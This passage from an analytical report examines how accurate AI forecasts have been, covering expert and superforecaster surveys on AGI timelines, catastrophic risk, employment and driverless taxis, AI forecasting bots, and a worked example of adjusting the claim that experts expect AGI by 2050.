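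Simply raising every forecast would have made some less accurate. The 15 Metaculus forecasters who expected 65.7% on FrontierMath had already overestimated the result, as had the AI Digest participants on SWE-bench Verified.

### Who was closest, and the wider economy

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever those leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Superforecasters were also more cautious than experts about AI in the XPT. By spring 2026 this had reversed on at least one question. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

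*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, has also held up better than most forecasts. Its creators estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described. But it underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue may be the hardest thing for optimists to judge, since Todd's own forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies for the end of 2026 may be too high.

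Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd accepts that it hasn't. They deserve some credit, because several company leaders were warning that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But extending the recent trend would have given the same forecast, so the correct forecasts show little skill. Economic effects may also take longer to appear, and the forecasters who underestimated what AI could do may turn out to have underestimated these effects too.

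Some forecasts that depart from the trend will be more revealing. LEAP's median expert expects US white-collar employment to grow much more slowly through 2030 than its trend, and a quarter of experts expect it to fall by more than 4%. If employment stays on trend, the experts will have overestimated AI's effect on jobs after underestimating its abilities.

Driverless taxis will provide an earlier test. They made about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected 7% in 2027, the median member of the public 5% and the median superforecaster 2%. Experts who expected fast growth pointed to Waymo, which had been more than doubling its trips every year, while the doubters pointed to snow, regulation and a long history of broken promises about self-driving cars. If the share in 2027 is below 4.5%, the superforecasters' median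 will have been closer than the experts'.

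## Weighing verdicts that cannot be checked yet

The most quoted AI forecasts are about when machines will match human workers, whether AI will cause a catastrophe and how governments will respond. Almost none have reached their deadlines, so no panel has a track record on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

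### AGI, catastrophe and the world in 2035

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same 80% for superforecasters, with a median year of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 50%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the verdict. The figure is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly.

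A few weeks later, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert's probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, except for the last row, which comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
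| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | – |

The answers fit together well, though consistent answers can still all be wrong. LEAP's median expert had given rapid progress a 20% chance in February. If anything short of rapid progress carried the same risk as slow progress, the overall risk by 2050 would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes abroad about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from spring 2026. Respondents used separate sliders to rate how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be and how coherent international AI governance would be. More than 80% expected governance to be closer to fragmented than coherent. On the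 ability to build the most advanced AI, 46% leaned towards concentration and 54% towards diffusion, and only 10% placed the slider between 40 and 60.

Brandt and Segal describe the 46% as expecting two or three developers and the 54% as expecting dozens. The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, uses those descriptions only for the two ends of the slider. Someone who expected eight developers had to guess where to place that answer, and counting the developers in 2035 will not show whose score was right.

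The majority also depends on the respondents' ages. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over leaned towards concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. Since 41% of the people who gave their age were 65 or over, a younger sample could have produced the opposite majority.

Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey rated how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* says that these respondents called such an accident the most likely trigger for change, but the ratings don't show that they considered an accident likely.

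### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

One response to the missing record is to trust whoever has forecast well so far. This argument has four premises.

1. Some people forecast near-term events better than others because of skill and not luck.
2. The same skill works over decades.
3. It works for AI as well as for the subjects on which they earned their record.
4. Skilled forecasters give different long-run answers from other people.

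There is good evidence that skill in near-term forecasting lasts, since organisers can select people in one tournament and test them in the next. There is much less evidence of skill in forecasting decades ahead. In the 25-year political forecasts that Tetlock collected, specialists did better than other experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

Forecasting skill may not carry over to AI either. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that superforecasters earned their status by forecasting near-term political events. The XPT superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the domain experts did, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

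The Forecasting Research Institute also compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore probably change the tournament's risk estimates very little.

Nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare forecasters' accuracy only with their opinions about long-run risks, not with the accuracy of those opinions. The comparison therefore does not show whether accurate forecasters are better at judging these risks.

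The test could also have missed a real link, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly and noise weakens correlations:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is lasting rather than noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and the reliabilities are 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15. With 169 participants, chance can produce correlations of that size, so the link would be easy to miss. Most participants were also experts or proven forecasters, and a link that is clear across the whole population can be hard to see among people who are all fairly skilled.

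More XPT questions resolve in 2030, which will allow the institute to compare long-run views with accuracy over five to eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he doesn't, both will have excellent Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. The outcome both groups expect would therefore provide very little evidence about which group to trust.

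### Near-term indicators

An organiser can instead look for a near-term question whose answer should change people's views on the long-run question. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, one of the panel's organisers calls such questions "cruxy" and says they have a high value of information. LEAP designed its fourth survey around one possible crux, whether AI will speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion in what AI can do.

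The catastrophe forecasts show how an indicator would work. If progress up to 2030 turns out to be rapid, someone who accepts the median expert's figures should raise their estimate of the risk by 2050 from 2% to 5%. If it is slow, they should lower it to 1%. However, people in 2030 will be able to check only how fast AI progressed, not whether rapid progress really means a 5% risk.

Some indicators also barely distinguish slow AI progress from rapid progress. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the same growth rate would give about $27 billion in 2026. A result near that figure would be compatible with either scenario.

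An indicator can also fail to count the kind of event it was meant to measure. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A panellist who expected governments to intervene soon therefore gets no credit for it, despite being right about something important.

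### Predicting other people's answers

An organiser can also reward people for predicting a separate panel's answers, which takes weeks to check instead of decades. If the two groups can't communicate, working out what the evidence supports may be a good way to predict what other careful people will say.

But a researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 40%, and knows that most colleagues say about 5%, will get the best score by answering 5%. The organiser should therefore ask separately for the researcher's own estimate. Shared mistakes are also still a problem, as they are when a later panel votes on the outcome.

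In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience would exist, and also had them predict their peers' answers. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider the subject especially important. Someone who predicted this group's answers well may simply have known the community well.

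### Exchanges between people who disagree

Organisers can also ask people with opposing views to work out together why they disagree. Sarma and colleagues think it would help decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. If they differ over facts, an event in the nearer future may settle part of the argument.

LEAP members' written explanations suggest an earlier test of their views on catastrophe. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If it happens, the forecast chance that it comes by 2031 is one in four, or about 16% overall. Both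 sides could then see how governments respond.

The evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from questions that resolve soon. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Those teams could learn from their mistakes, but a group discussing the year 2100 gets no such feedback, so its members may converge on the view of whoever argues best.

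### AI forecasters as a new baseline

"No change" is a poor baseline for questions about AGI or catastrophe, because it always predicts that neither will happen. AI forecasting systems can provide a better one, since they can research a question and give a probability at low cost. Several comparisons in 2026 found their accuracy close to that of skilled humans.

Metaculus regularly compares ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026 they forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For yes-or-no questions, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives this score when the answer is yes:

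Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the answer is no, the score uses the probabilities of "no". In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap means a probability about 0.3% lower and could easily be due to chance. Choosing the right bots mattered much more, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

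The ForecastBench finding that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters is less certain, because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually help them.

On some of the questions, AI systems can also see the current price on a prediction market. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the records of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had clearly beaten the market price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. On these questions, a high score may mainly reflect staying close to the price.

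AI has also done well at forecasting company earnings. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared forecasts from the startup Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and Samaya's did better 40 times out of 50. Luck alone would almost never produce that result. But most large US companies report higher earnings than analysts predict, so raising each of Wall Street's estimates a little might also improve on them often.

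All these tests used short-run questions with clear outcomes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes where AI forecasters remain largely untested or have done badly:

- **Conditional questions** ask how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.
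- **Causal questions** ask what difference an event would make. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study them, because they can replay the same game with one thing changed and see what happens.
- **Questions about AI progress** have caught out both humans and machines. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

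LEAP's most-quoted questions are of these kinds. Its catastrophe forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses, and its AGI dates are forecasts of AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophic risks in September 2026. In its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models search the web and give new probabilities every week. An organiser could use a system like this to test dozens of wordings of a question before showing it to any expert. But if its forecasts match LEAP's, the match will be weak confirmation, because the models may have found LEAP's figures while searching.

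### Taking one verdict through the checks

Suppose a reader sees the claim "AI experts expect AGI by 2050", based on LEAP's spring 2026 survey. This table shows how each check might change the dates. Several adjustments are rough and draw on other surveys.

| After checking | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published dates, if AGI comes before 2100) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
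| Question type | 2042 | 2058 | 2091 |
| Membership | 2042 | 2058 | 2091 |
| Wording | 2041 | 2058 | 2092 |
| Midpoint answers | 2041 | 2058 | 2092 |
| Aggregation rule | 2036 | 2058 | After 2100 |
| Stability | 2036 | 2058 | After 2100 |
| Scored record | 2034 | 2050 | After 2100 |

**Question type.** This dated forecast can eventually be scored, but only by a panel vote. The published dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, and assume the probability rises steadily between the published dates and then up to 2100, the even-chance date moves to about 2058. News stories may also describe a different event from the one forecast. *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, a Gizmodo article about an earlier LEAP report, treated AGI and superintelligence as the same, but LEAP's AGI only has to outperform 90% of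 professionals.

The superforecasters' median date was only three years earlier than the experts', but this similarity doesn't justify a narrower range, since both groups follow much the same news. Staff at leading AI labs are underrepresented on the panel and may expect AGI sooner, but without their answers to the same question there is no good basis for an adjustment.

**Wording.** LEAP has published results for only one version of the question. In ESPAI, two ways of asking for the same forecast gave dates 17 years apart, so an 8-year error from wording would be unsurprising. If errors follow a bell curve, that adds about 5 years of uncertainty to the 16 between the first two dates. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total is √(16² + 5²), or about 17 years, and the early date moves by only a year. The definition of AGI is also slightly unclear, because a footnote to the institute's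 post describes it as beating "the top human performance", a stricter standard.

**Midpoint answers.** Members who had little idea whether AGI would come before 2100 may have answered 50%. When asked for a year, such members may have chosen 2050 because it is a round number. The medians can't show how common these guesses were, so this report does not adjust the dates.

The published range seems to combine the experts' individual answers by taking medians, which leaves out much of the disagreement between them. In the institute's study of the US economy, averaging the economists' distributions made their range for growth to 2030 about 30% wider. A similar widening of the published range would move its early date to 2036 and its late date past 2100.

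The spring survey has only one round of answers, so nobody can calculate how stable they are. The verdict should at least carry a date, because ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years between consecutive waves.

In the forecasts scored so far, LEAP's experts have mostly expected progress on AI benchmarks to take longer than it did, sometimes by years. They have not shown the same bias on AI's wider effects, and AGI as LEAP defines it requires much more than high test scores. A compromise is to shorten the remaining wait by a quarter, which moves the even-chance date from 2058 to 2050. The late date stays after 2100, because excessive caution about benchmarks is weak evidence about obstacles that might last for decades.

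The reader could then say, "Judging by a panel from spring 2026, there is a 25% chance of AGI by 2034, about an even chance by 2050, and at least a 25% chance that it won't come this century." The middle date is 2050 again by coincidence. Without the final adjustment it would be 2058, and if the reader had halved the wait it would be 2042.
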